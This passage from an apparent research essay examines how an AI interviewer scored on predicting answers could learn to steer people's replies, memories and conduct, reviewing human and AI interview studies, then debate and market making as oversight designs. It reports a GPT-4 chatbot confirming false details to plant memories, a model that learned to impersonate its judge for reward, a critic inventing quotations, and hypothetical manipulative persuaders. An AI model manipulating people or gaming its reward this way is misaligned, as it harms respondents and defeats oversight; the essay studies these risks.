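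This is good evidence that an expectation can change how a suspect comes across, though it doesn't show how often innocent people confess. Evidence on confessions comes from real cases, and Kassin reports that 15% to 25% of the wrongful convictions then known had included a confession as evidence. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reviews the tactics that lead innocent people to confess and the people most vulnerable to them. A false confession can do lasting damage even if the suspect knows throughout that it is false and withdraws it the next morning, because the police still have a record of it.

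### Wording and memory

The experiments so far deal mainly with what people say during an interview. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) asked whether the wording of a question could also change what people remember. Later experiments on AI-led witness interviews used parts of their approach.

In the first experiment, 45 students watched seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, they described the accident and then estimated how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. For some of the students, the question used one of four other verbs instead of "hit." The table shows the average estimates beside ratings from *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?* (Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg, 2024). For those ratings, people said what speed each verb implied about an accident they hadn't seen.

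| Verb | Estimated speed after seeing the films, 1974 (mph) | Speed the verb implied, 2024 (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Smashed | 40.8 | 60.9 |
| Collided | 39.3 | 49.8 |
| Bumped | 38.1 | 18.7 |
| Hit | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Contacted | 31.8 | 20.7 |

The students were poor judges of speed. They estimated an average of 37.7 mph for a staged crash at 20 mph, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two crashes at 40 mph, so a verb could easily sway them. It is hard to explain why "bumped" produced higher estimates than "hit" in 1974, since modern readers think it implies a much gentler accident. The word's connotations may have changed, or the result may be noise, since only nine students heard each verb.

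The claim about memory comes from the second experiment. After watching the same film of a multiple-car accident, 50 students got the "smashed" question, 50 got the "hit" question and 50 got no question about speed. The average estimates were 10.46 mph for "smashed" and 8.00 mph for "hit". A week later, all of them answered the question "Did you see any broken glass?", although the film showed none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the group that got no question about speed.

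Loftus and Palmer concluded that people merge what they saw with what a later question implies, and afterwards can't tell which details came from which. The week's delay supports this explanation, because the question about glass didn't repeat the verb. But in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, Rolf Zwaan, a psychologist preparing a replication in about 20 languages, reports that Loftus recently told him participants may have heard breaking glass in the film. If so, some of those who said yes may have been combining a real sound with the suggestion in the question.

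Neither effect would have helped a forecaster much. Based on the reported test statistic, the verb accounts for about 4% of the variation in speed estimates in the second experiment. "Smashed" raised the share of yes answers about the glass from 12% to 32%, which made the answer less predictable and lowered an honest forecaster's expected score from −0.367 to −0.627. To improve its score with a false memory, an interviewer would have to implant it in almost everyone, or choose one that most people already half believed.

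The effect on speed estimates has also been hard to repeat. Holmes and colleagues list several earlier failures, along with studies that found the effect only in particular groups or settings. They then tested it online with 1,204 people. Two experiments compared "smashed" with "hit", and a third compared "smashed" with the milder "contacted". None showed an overall difference in estimated speed.

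Students in the original study wrote an account of each accident before answering, a step that earlier replications left out. Holmes and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to write one, and it made no clear difference. Among those who wrote one, people with longer descriptions were less affected by the verb. But they may have noticed more to begin with, so this doesn't show that asking for a longer account reduces the verb's effect. The researchers also used a single nine-second clip, so their results don't rule out an effect for other accidents.

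Outright misinformation changes answers more reliably. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) showed people a video of a car accident made in the game Grand Theft Auto. In a second session, participants read statements from supposed fellow witnesses, some of which described the wrong traffic sign. Misled participants then chose the correct sign less often than a control group did.

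People might have known the right sign but given the wrong one because they thought the researchers wanted it. To reduce that motive, Wiechert and colleagues repeated the experiment with four possible answers instead of two and had participants bet points on how confident they were. The effect shrank but didn't disappear, so part of the original effect probably came from people going along with the researchers and part from a real failure of memory. Participants got the false information from statements, but a question with a false presupposition can convey it too.

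### Predicting your own behaviour and then doing it

Asking people what they will do can change what they do. Steven Sherman showed this in *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980). He asked some people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When later asked to collect, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not.

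People overestimated how generous they would be, but predicting it made them more generous, which partly corrected the error. Asking people to predict whether they would sing over the telephone, or write an essay against their own views, made them less likely to do it. Researchers now call these changes in behaviour the question-behaviour effect.

In the charity experiment, people's conduct moved closer to their predictions, but it became harder to forecast because it also moved away from near-certain refusal. If only 4% of people volunteer, a forecaster who gives everyone a 4% chance of volunteering has an expected score of −0.168. When 31% volunteer, the forecaster can also use each person's own prediction, but the expected score would be only −0.322 even if every volunteer had predicted yes.

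The average effect is much smaller than Sherman's. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests with about 55,000 participants. The average difference between groups was 0.24 standard deviations, and it fell to 0.15 after they adjusted for studies that probably went unpublished. By a standard conversion, an effect of 0.15 would raise a behaviour from 50% of people to about 57%. Sherman's charity result is about 1.3 on the same scale.

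The averages below, which don't include the adjustment for unpublished studies, show how much the effect depends on the setting.

| Type of study | Average effect |
|---|---|
| People predicted what they would do | 0.29 |
| People stated what they intended to do | 0.12 |
| Behaviour measured in a laboratory | 0.38 |
| Behaviour measured in the field | 0.17 |
| Students | 0.31 |
| Other people | 0.12 |
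| Risky or undesirable behaviour | −0.05 |

The average effects for stated intentions and for risky behaviour are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Effects measured after longer delays tended to be smaller. In the trend Wood and colleagues report, an effect measured after a month would be about 0.17 smaller than one measured on the same day. That trend comes mostly from comparing different studies, so other differences between them may explain part of it. Some studies found effects up to a year later.

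Even a small effect could improve the interviewer's score if it chose the right behaviour to ask about. Suppose 70% of people would do something anyway, and asking them to predict whether they will do it has an effect of 0.15. The share rises to about 75%, and the expected forecasting score improves by about 0.05. If only 30% would have done it, the same effect raises the share to 36% and worsens the score by about 0.04. An interviewer graded on forecasting what people later do would therefore do best by asking them to predict things that most of them were going to do anyway.

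*A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which Morwitz and Fitzsimons (2004) asked people a general question about whether they intended to buy candy bars. The question made people more likely to choose brands they already liked and less likely to choose brands they disliked. This kind of influence makes behaviour easier to predict because people act more consistently on their existing preferences. It is also fairly benign compared with persuading someone to want something new.

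Another explanation is that people act to avoid the discomfort of not doing what they said they would do or believe they should do. If so, a question could lead Dana to leave her job because she had told the interviewer she would. Spangenberg and colleagues found some support for both explanations and for two others. Wood and colleagues found little support for the main explanations, so nobody can yet say which kind of change a given question is likely to cause.

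### Open-ended questions

Investigators who want to avoid suggesting answers usually start by letting people talk. The best-studied method is the cognitive interview, which psychologists developed for witnesses. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene again, report everything that comes to mind, and go through events in a different order or from another person's viewpoint. The interviewer then asks more specific questions that build on what the witness has already mentioned.

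*The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) combined 25 years of research on the interview method of that name. Compared with other interviews, the method produced a large increase in correct details (a standardised difference of about 1.20) and a small increase in errors (about 0.24). The increase in correct details is much larger than any of the average effects of influence above. However, the method improves recall of events, and the benefit may not carry over to opinions or plans.

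Leading wording can change people's answers even after an open question. The students in Loftus and Palmer's experiments described each accident in their own words before they heard the loaded verb, and the verb still affected their answers. Training doesn't necessarily remove an interviewer's expectations either. British police learn an approach called PEACE, which tells them not to assume guilt. In a survey by Shawyer and Milne (2015), 97.1% of officers trained in it said that they at least sometimes believed fraud suspects were guilty before interviewing them. That could mean anything from sometimes to always, so the figure doesn't show how often this belief affects an interview.

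Answers to open questions are also much harder to predict. A witness told "Tell me everything you remember" could say almost anything, but the reply to "Was the car red?" will probably be yes, no or "I don't know". An asked-answer score would therefore discourage open questions, as it does diagnostic ones.

### Which scores would reward each technique

The techniques differ in whether they change a reply, a memory or later conduct, and in how long researchers have tracked the change. The table lists the scores that could reward each technique when it makes the graded answers more lopsided. The exception is the open-ended interview, where the reward comes from learning about the respondent.

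| Technique | What it changes | How long the change lasts | Scores that could reward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree-or-disagree statements; "forbid" or "allow" | The reply | Shown only for that reply | Asked-answer |
| Questions that assume a trait | Which true examples people give, and how they come across | Shown during the interview | Asked-answer |
| Questions that presume guilt | How suspects come across, and sometimes whether they confess | Shown during the interview; the record of a confession remains | Asked-answer |
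| Loaded verbs | Estimates and perhaps memory | A week in the original study, but replications often find no effect on estimates | Asked-answer; held-out after the interview if memory changes |
| False statements about an event | Reports and memory | Until a later memory test | Held-out after the interview; asked-answer for later questions |
| Asking people to predict their behaviour | Later conduct | Usually fades, but sometimes lasts for months | Held-out after the interview, if it covers conduct |
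| Open-ended interviewing | How much people recall | Shown during the interview | Information gain; either held-out score |

Replacing the asked-answer score with a held-out score taken after the interview would remove most of the reward for the first three techniques, unless people later stuck to what they had said. It would still reward changing people's memories or conduct, which is the more serious kind of influence. The trend in Wood and colleagues' data suggests that waiting a month before collecting the held-out answers would weaken the reward for asking prediction questions, though a few effects might last that long. Scoring against baseline answers removes the reward for all of these changes.

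Most of the measured effects are small, and several would lower a forecaster's score. These results are more reassuring about ordinary questions than about a trained interviewer. The researchers chose a few wordings in advance (Loftus and Palmer, for example, tested five verbs) and reported their average effects across all participants, including for wordings that did nothing. Reinforcement learning could try thousands of wordings, drop the ones that backfire and keep whichever work best on each kind of person.

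## Studies of AI interviewers with real respondents

Researchers have used AI interviewers with thousands of real people. These systems followed written instructions or a script and were not trained on a prediction score. The results can therefore show whether an AI's questions change people's answers, but not whether a model trained on such a score would learn to change them.

### Misleading questions with confirming feedback

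Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, set out to mislead people on purpose. They showed 200 participants a silent security video of a shop robbery, had them play Pac-Man for two and a half minutes, and randomly assigned them to four groups of 50:

- The control group had no interview.
- The survey group filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false details.
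- The scripted chatbot group got the same questions one at a time from a chatbot that didn't react to their answers.
- The generative chatbot group got the same questions, and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, commented on their answers.

One misleading question was about a security camera at the spot where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. When a participant said yes, GPT-4 confirmed the answer, added that the camera had probably recorded the car and perhaps the robbers' faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail. The researchers had told it to do this, and to tell people who disagreed that their answer didn't fit the evidence or what most people had said. When another question came up and one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, GPT-4 replied that this didn't match the records. The participant later reported seeing a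 tattoo, although none of the robbers had one.

After another game, all four groups answered 25 follow-up questions on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and 194 of the 200 participants answered them again a week later. Chan and colleagues counted a false memory whenever someone gave an answer on the yes side of the scale about one of the five false details.

| Group | False memories straight away | False memories a week later |
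|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of answers, not of people. The average participant in the generative chatbot group had 1.82 false memories out of a possible five.

The difference between the survey and the scripted chatbot was small enough to be due to chance, so the chat format may not have mattered. GPT-4's comments raised the average number of false memories from 1.34 to 1.82, a difference that would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.04). A human interviewer who gave the same false confirmation might have produced as many false memories, but no group tested that. The experiment is therefore better evidence about confirming feedback than about language models, although a language model can give that feedback cheaply and tailor it to each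 person's answers.

The false memories in the generative group lasted the week, but the gap with the control group narrowed from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4 because the control group's errors nearly doubled. The control participants had never had a misleading interview, but they had already answered follow-up questions, such as whether one of the robbers had a tattoo, and those questions may have suggested false details.

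Chan and colleagues also report that people in the generative group were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, with averages of 1.02 and 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3. But every false memory they counted scores at least 1 on that scale, so the control group's average must include zeros from people who had no false memories. The confidence measure therefore partly reflects how many false memories people had.

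The false details made people's answers harder to predict, as the loaded verbs did in earlier memory experiments. A forecaster given only the rates in the table would have an expected logarithmic score on the immediate follow-up questions of −0.342 for the control group and −0.656 for the generative group. A forecaster also given the interviews could score higher, because someone whom GPT-4 had just praised for remembering the car would probably mention it again. An interviewer graded on predicting answers to its own questions could therefore raise its score by confirming a detail and then asking about it again.

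The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and no independent group seems to have repeated it with a newer model. Newer models might refuse to confirm false details, or they might confirm them more convincingly. The nearest follow-up is *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), in which some of the same researchers inserted false information into chatbot conversations with 180 people. According to PsyPost's news report on the study, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, the misleading chatbots produced the most false memories but left people with the least confidence in what they recalled.

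### Asking people to explain their political views

Most AI interviewers don't feed people false details, and the one Austin and colleagues tested in December 2024 was instructed not to ask leading questions. They asked 2,243 American adults about letting undocumented immigrants stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and about raising tariffs. They randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. The first group only chose answers on a seven-point scale. The second chose answers and then explained each one in response to a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" The third chose answers and then talked to an AI interviewer that could ask up to three follow-up questions. The fourth talked to the AI first and chose answers afterwards, and the fifth only talked to the AI.

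Compared with the fixed question, the AI drew out an average of 0.75 more reasons on immigration (95% interval 0.65 to 0.85) and 0.63 more on tariffs (95% interval 0.53 to 0.72).

Later in the same survey, after some questions about personality and politics, people rated both policies again. Austin and colleagues measured how far each new answer was from the middle of the scale (0 to 3 steps) and subtracted the same distance for the person's first answer. The result ranges from −3 to 3, and a positive number means the second answer was more extreme. The table compares the two groups that explained their answers afterwards with the group that never explained them, with 95% intervals in brackets.

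| Effect of explaining | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Move towards an extreme, AI interview | 0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) | 0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |
| Move towards an extreme, fixed question | 0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | 0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) |
| Extra people who changed their answer, AI interview | 13 points (9 to 18) | 8 points (4 to 11) |
| Extra people who changed their answer, fixed question | 6 points (2 to 11) | 3 points (−1 to 7) |

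The lower limit of 0.02 for tariffs may be a misprint for 0.002, since the other intervals are roughly symmetrical.

These effects are small. A shift of 0.064 is equivalent to one person in 16 moving a single step further from the middle while nobody else moves. On immigration, the fixed question had nearly the same effect on extremity as the AI interview, so most of that shift may come from simply explaining a view. Ohio State University's summary of the study, *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), attributes the polarization to the AI interview and omits this comparison. However, the AI interview did make more people change their answers than the fixed question did.

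The group that talked to the AI first showed the larger shift described earlier, about a third of a point towards letting immigrants stay (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57), or roughly 0.18 standard deviations. But before choosing an answer, that group read an extra sentence asking them to sum up their thoughts now that they had discussed the issue and "thought it through", so the interview may not explain all of the difference.

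Obvious bias by the interviewer probably doesn't explain these shifts. A language model that checked the transcripts found that the AI had broken an instruction in about half of the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once. It flagged the AI for correcting people in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back in about 5%, but many of the flagged pushbacks were harmless requests for examples or details.

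A trained interviewer could also look for the kinds of people who are easiest to influence, but this study gives little sign that some kinds are easier to influence than others. Austin and colleagues made 588 comparisons to test whether the interview's effects depended on traits such as personality, education or party. The interval excluded zero in 22 of them, and about 29 would be expected to do so by chance if there were no real differences.

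Tailoring or conversation doesn't necessarily make an AI more persuasive either. Argyle et al. (2025) tested four ways of using language models to change people's minds. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a generic message, some read one written to fit their demographics, some debated with the AI for six turns, and some had a motivational interview, a counselling technique that uses questions to bring out people's own reasons for change. All four approaches were about equally persuasive.

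### Whether stronger opinions are easier to predict

More extreme answers can be harder to predict if people move in opposite directions. Suppose 10% of people oppose a policy, 80% are neutral and 10% support it. If half of the neutral people split evenly between the two sides, the distribution becomes 30/40/30, and an honest forecaster's expected score falls from −0.639 to −1.089. But the answers would become very easy to predict if an interview pushed nearly everyone to the end of the scale they already leaned towards, and the forecaster could tell from the transcript which end that was.

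The AI interviews in Austin and colleagues' experiment probably didn't have that effect. A forecaster that always predicted people would repeat their first answer would have been wrong 13 percentage points more often on immigration after an AI interview than without one. The transcript might help the forecaster anticipate some of the changes, but that help would have to outweigh the uncertainty the interview had created.

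It is also hard to tell whether the interview distorted people's views or clarified them. Someone who answers a survey question without having thought about it first relies on whatever comes to mind, so an interview that brings out more reasons may produce a better-considered answer. But people who have just stated a position tend to look for reasons to justify it, and may become more certain than their reasons warrant. Austin and colleagues discuss both possibilities, and a small move towards the extremes is consistent with either. They asked the questions again within the same survey, so we don't know whether the new answers lasted. Even if they did, that wouldn't show which explanation is right, because steering by the interviewer could also produce lasting answers.

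*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes a study with a similar problem. Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland had an AI interview people about why they don't invest in the stock market, and their answers predicted the choices they made in a follow-up survey eight months later. The interviews may have uncovered beliefs that people already had, or they may have helped people form beliefs that they then acted on.

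### Interviewers designed to avoid leading questions

Geiecke and Jaravel built an open-source AI interviewer whose instructions follow advice from sociologists. It lets respondents raise topics themselves, asks follow-up questions to clarify each point, asks about concrete events instead of abstractions, and tries to understand people as they understand themselves. In one project it asked 466 Americans what gives their lives meaning, and they wrote 142% more words than people normally did in open text boxes. They mentioned pets about as often as religion and spirituality, which would have been hard to anticipate when writing a fixed list of answers. In another project it interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election.

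Geiecke and Jaravel judged the interviews in several ways:

- Trained sociologists compared the transcripts with what an average human expert could have achieved over the same text chat, and rated them about equal.
- A separate team of sociologists graded AI interviews alongside real interviews by human experts, and the AI's grades approached the humans'.
- Respondents rated how well the interview captured their views, how confident they were in their answers and whether they had learned anything.
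- Respondents said whether they would rather have had a human interviewer or a text box.
- The researchers counted words, and sociologists rated how deeply each transcript let them understand the respondent.

The results were good across a wide range of topics, which is reasonable evidence that AI interviews can be useful and pleasant. But none of these measures would reliably detect a changed belief. If the interviewer had talked Dana into wanting to leave the hospital, she might well say that the transcript captured her views, that she felt confident and that she had learned something about herself. A sociologist could spot a leading question in the transcript but would have no record of what Dana thought before the interview. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint for impartiality, but these ratings have the same limitation, because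 people who don't notice a nudge have no reason to mark the interviewer down for it.

One of Geiecke and Jaravel's checks goes beyond the interview. After interviewing Americans about how they expected new government policies to work, they used a separate survey with fixed answer choices to test whether the explanations were relevant more widely. The survey helps show that the interviewer didn't simply suggest those explanations to its respondents, but it can't show whether any one person's view changed.

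Instructions not to influence people also don't always work. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) compared five AI interviews with six interviews by students, all about politics and with the same guidelines. The students accounted for 75% of the cases in which an interviewer suggested an answer. The AI, GPT-4 Turbo, accounted for 67% of the cases in which an interviewer judged an answer, usually by praising it, as when it called someone's definition of politics "quite insightful". These percentages are rough because there were so few interviews. But the praise is a mild form of the feedback that Chan and colleagues used, and the AI gave it even though the guidelines prohibited it and nothing rewarded it.

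### Scoring interviews by what people say later

Digital twin studies come closest to grading an interviewer on prediction, because they use the interview to forecast a person's later answers. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* tested how much an AI interviewer adds to such forecasts. The researchers interviewed American homeowners for about half an hour about windows, doors and a particular brand. They randomly assigned 139 people to an AI interviewer that could ask follow-up questions and 154 to fixed questions. Everyone then rated two mailers and two commercials from 1 to 5 and ranked two sets of marketing claims. A language model predicted each person's responses from their transcript and other background information.

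People spoke for 8.1 minutes in the AI interviews, compared with 4.3 in the fixed interviews, and the researchers identified 238 distinct customer needs in the AI interviews, compared with 188 in the fixed ones. But the predictions were no more accurate. The study measures accuracy as 1 minus a quarter of the average absolute error in rating points, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and the worst possible forecast scores 0.

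| Information given to the twin | Rating accuracy, AI interview group | Rating accuracy, fixed-question group |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.731 | 0.726 |
| Demographics, interview and personal traits | 0.743 | 0.742 |

In the AI group, adding the transcript and questionnaires on traits such as price consciousness reduced the average prediction error from about 1.08 points to 1.03. The improvement might be due to chance, and some of it may come from the questionnaires rather than the transcript.

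Follow-up questions didn't help much in Su and colleagues' study of everyday dilemmas either. For the 26 participants who answered both kinds, a predictor matched 40.2% of their choices using adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% using fixed ones. Su and colleagues then had another language model look for the cause of 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the other options, so the errors came mostly from missing evidence rather than from the predictor overlooking it.

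These interviewers were not rewarded for accurate predictions. If the window company had rewarded them for the twins' accuracy, they could have greatly increased their reward by making people's ratings more alike, as described earlier. If ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, a twin that predicts 3 for everyone misses by an average of 1.2 points and has an accuracy of 0.70. If a flattering conversation about the brand left half of the participants giving 4 and the other half giving 5, a twin that predicted 4 for everyone would have an accuracy of 0.875 without using any information about individual participants. The real twins reached only 0.815, even when the researchers gave them participants' own explanations of the ratings being predicted.

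Much weaker influence on respondents would match the gain from honest questioning. The interview and trait questionnaires together reduced the average prediction error by about 0.05 points in the AI group, so an interviewer would improve its score by the same amount if it narrowed people's ratings enough to reduce the error by another 0.05 points. A trained interviewer might find better honest questions than these untrained ones did, but the gain from honest questioning was very small to begin with.

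The most promising honest questions are also hard to distinguish from steering. When the researchers gave the twins a participant's response to one mailer or commercial, accuracy on the other rose from 0.743 to 0.787, a much larger gain than the interview had produced. Su and colleagues likewise recommend asking about situations that closely resemble the decisions to be predicted. But if an interviewer asks Dana about a transfer to a daytime clinic just before the held-out question about the same transfer, she may repeat her first answer only to be consistent. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by asking their own fixed follow-ups after the dilemmas, when the questions could no longer affect the choices.

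No published study seems to have trained an interviewer on a prediction score in live conversations with real people. The nearest recent work is *VISTA* (2026), a system that personalises a language model using a few survey answers. Like Wang and colleagues' polling system, it chooses each question from an existing list by how much the answer should reveal about the user's responses to a set of target questions. It stops when the expected information from the best remaining question is only a small fraction of that from the first. Because *VISTA* can't write or reword questions, it can't learn that a different wording would make the target answers easier to predict.

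## Debate and market making: separating the predictor from the persuader

An interviewer model with an asked-answer score earns a single reward for both forecasting the reply and choosing the question that influences it. Debate and market making are two proposals for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. In both, the models that do the influencing earn nothing for an accurate forecast. Neither proposal is about interviews, but a developer could split up an interviewer's work in a similar way.

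### Debate and cross-examination

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game between two models. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which model gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards each model for winning.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle one small point instead of comparing every destination. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show where this holds.

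A debater can't gain just by making the verdict predictable, because a verdict certain to favour Bob is the worst possible result for Alice. But an interviewer with an asked-answer score gets the same score whether it makes Dana certain to say yes or certain to say no. Debate rewards persuasion, so a trick that the judge misses is rewarded as much as good evidence.

Debate can still involve a forecaster. Human judges are expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict the judges' verdicts and using it to judge most debates. This model makes no statements, so it can't make the verdicts easier to predict. But the debaters may learn to exploit its mistakes.

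Cross-examination lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what either side has said since, so it can't adjust its answers to fit, and contradictions are easier to expose. This doesn't help when neither side can find the flaw in an argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a debater who claims a huge number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and says no range contains an actual factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding a range that contains a factor may take far too long.

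In their alternative, one model breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other gives each claim a probability. The first model earns a reward for correctly saying that a probability is too high or too low, and the second loses the same amount. If the first model can't tell where the errors are, the second wins. The design can reject correct arguments if small changes in the probabilities would overturn their conclusions. It is the form of debate closest to market making, but it forecasts whether claims are true, not what a person will say.

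### What sways the judges

Having an opponent seems to limit tricks without stopping them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model only had to convince the judge that its answers were right, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and well before the end of training almost every solution contained them. Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that earned more when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level as training continued, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic.

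Without a word limit, the critic won almost every round by writing long critiques. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution. They usually prompted the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for rejections overrode that instruction. An instruction not to ask leading questions could fail in the same way if asking them increased an interviewer's reward.

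People can also be swayed by rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI-written debate about which suspect was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side argued at extra length, used jargon, relied on logical fallacies or tried to fix the judge's attention on an early claim. The right and wrong sides used these tactics equally often, and the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only debates in which the tactic had already swayed at least one AI judge. Speaking order mattered more, with judges right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

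Even so, debate can help people more than hearing one side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific development before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where a single AI adviser argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Some of the debate group's gain may be illusory, since people who simply guessed again would have risen to about 50%. Results for AI judges were mixed. One model improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and another apparently fell from 85.3% to 78.9%.

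According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition is plausible for mathematics but not for Dana's plans, because no debater knows better than she does whether she wants to leave her job. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, limit their argument for debate to technical research questions that don't involve value judgements. Debate would suit an interview better if two models argued over whether Dana's transcript supports a forecast, with one of them pointing out any leading questions.

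### How market making works

The AI researcher Evan Hubinger assigns forecasting and persuasion to different models in *AI safety via market making* (2020). In the simplest version, the question has a yes-or-no answer and training goes as follows:

1. The predictor forecasts how likely a person will think "yes" is at the end of the process.
2. The persuader, which can consult the predictor, writes an argument meant to move that forecast as far as possible.
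3. The predictor sees the argument and forecasts again.
4. The two models repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing or they run out of rounds.
5. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

The developer grades each of the predictor's forecasts against the person's final probability and rewards the persuader for how far each argument moves the forecast. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the persuader.

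Suppose the question is whether a job at the daytime clinic would suit Dana, and the predictor starts at 70%. The persuader mentions that clinic staff must take their leave in August. The forecast falls to 40%, and the persuader gets a reward of 0.30. The persuader then mentions that the clinic helps with childcare, which raises the forecast to 55% and adds 0.15 to the reward. If nothing else moves the forecast and Dana also settles on 55%, training pushes all three forecasts towards 55%. A fully trained predictor would forecast 55% before Dana had read anything.

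The name comes from prediction markets, where traders buy shares that pay $1 if some event happens. If a share costs 50 cents and a trader can raise the chance of the event to 80%, the share is worth 80 cents to them. Someone who can lower the chance to 20% can profit equally by betting against the event. A steady price therefore suggests that nobody can still profit by changing the outcome. In Hubinger's version, the outcome is the person's opinion, and traders change it with arguments.

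Unlike an interviewer with an asked-answer score, Hubinger's predictor can raise its score only by improving its forecasts. It would score well if Dana read only arguments with obvious effects, but the persuader chooses the arguments and gets no reward for one whose effect the predictor has already forecast. The two models could share a network, as Kenton and colleagues' solver and critic did, as long as training gave each role its own reward.

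The predictor can still indirectly influence the person's answer, because the persuader argues against whatever it forecasts. A predictor might forecast 20% to draw out arguments for yes, if those arguments would leave the person almost certain. Hubinger therefore wants the predictor to forecast as though its output had no effect on the answer, and suggests inspecting the model during training to check this. He raises the same concern about a related proposal, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult it. Without a similar restriction, he writes, the model might act so that "the human consulting it becomes easier to predict", so the incentive to steer can arise even in a system that wasn't designed as an interviewer.

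The persuader needs a restriction too. Moving the forecast from 50% to 80% earns 0.30, but moving it up, back down and up again earns 0.90 if the predictor doesn't anticipate the reversals. A persuader that plans ahead could also release its information in small pieces to collect more rewards. Hubinger wants it to choose each argument only for its immediate effect, so that it uses its strongest argument first.

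### Stable opinions and selective evidence

A person's opinion can stop changing while it is still wrong. One commenter on Hubinger's post imagined a persuader whose first message convinces the person of something false and also gets them to ignore all later messages. The persuader earns a large reward, and the process appears to have settled because the forecast never moves again. Another commenter imagined the predictor telling the person to run out of the room, which would stop the forecast from changing because the person would never read the persuader's next argument. Hubinger accepts that people may find some false arguments more convincing than any true one, and notes that debate has the same problem. He hopes cross-examination will help, because a later persuader could earn a reward by questioning a saved copy of an earlier one and exposing its lie.

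Some opinions also take longer to settle than any training session allows. Dana, for example, might need months to decide whether to leave a job she has held for eight years. A commenter asked what the predictor would do if someone in 1690 were asked whether liberal democracy is a good idea. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the forecast might reflect little more than the person's background and mood. Hubinger would stop only when the forecast settles, but he says he can't predict how a trained model would handle a question that takes longer to settle than any it has seen.

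Another commenter used coins to show that a persuader could keep changing someone's mind with true but selective evidence. Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins have landed heads, and a person has to estimate how many did. Both models can see every coin, but the person sees only the coins the persuader reveals, one per round for 20 rounds. The person counts each hidden coin as half a head, which is reasonable if the persuader picks coins at random. The estimate starts at 500, rises by 0.5 for each head revealed, and falls by 0.5 for each tail.

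With random picks, the person will see about 12 heads and 8 tails and finish at about 502. An accurate predictor forecasts 502, even though it can see that the answer is 600. Each coin moves the forecast by a little under 0.5 on average, so the persuader earns something every round. It would earn nothing if the predictor announced the right answer and the person believed it. A persuader that chose which coins to show could leave the person at 510 with only heads, or at 490 with only tails, without showing anything false.

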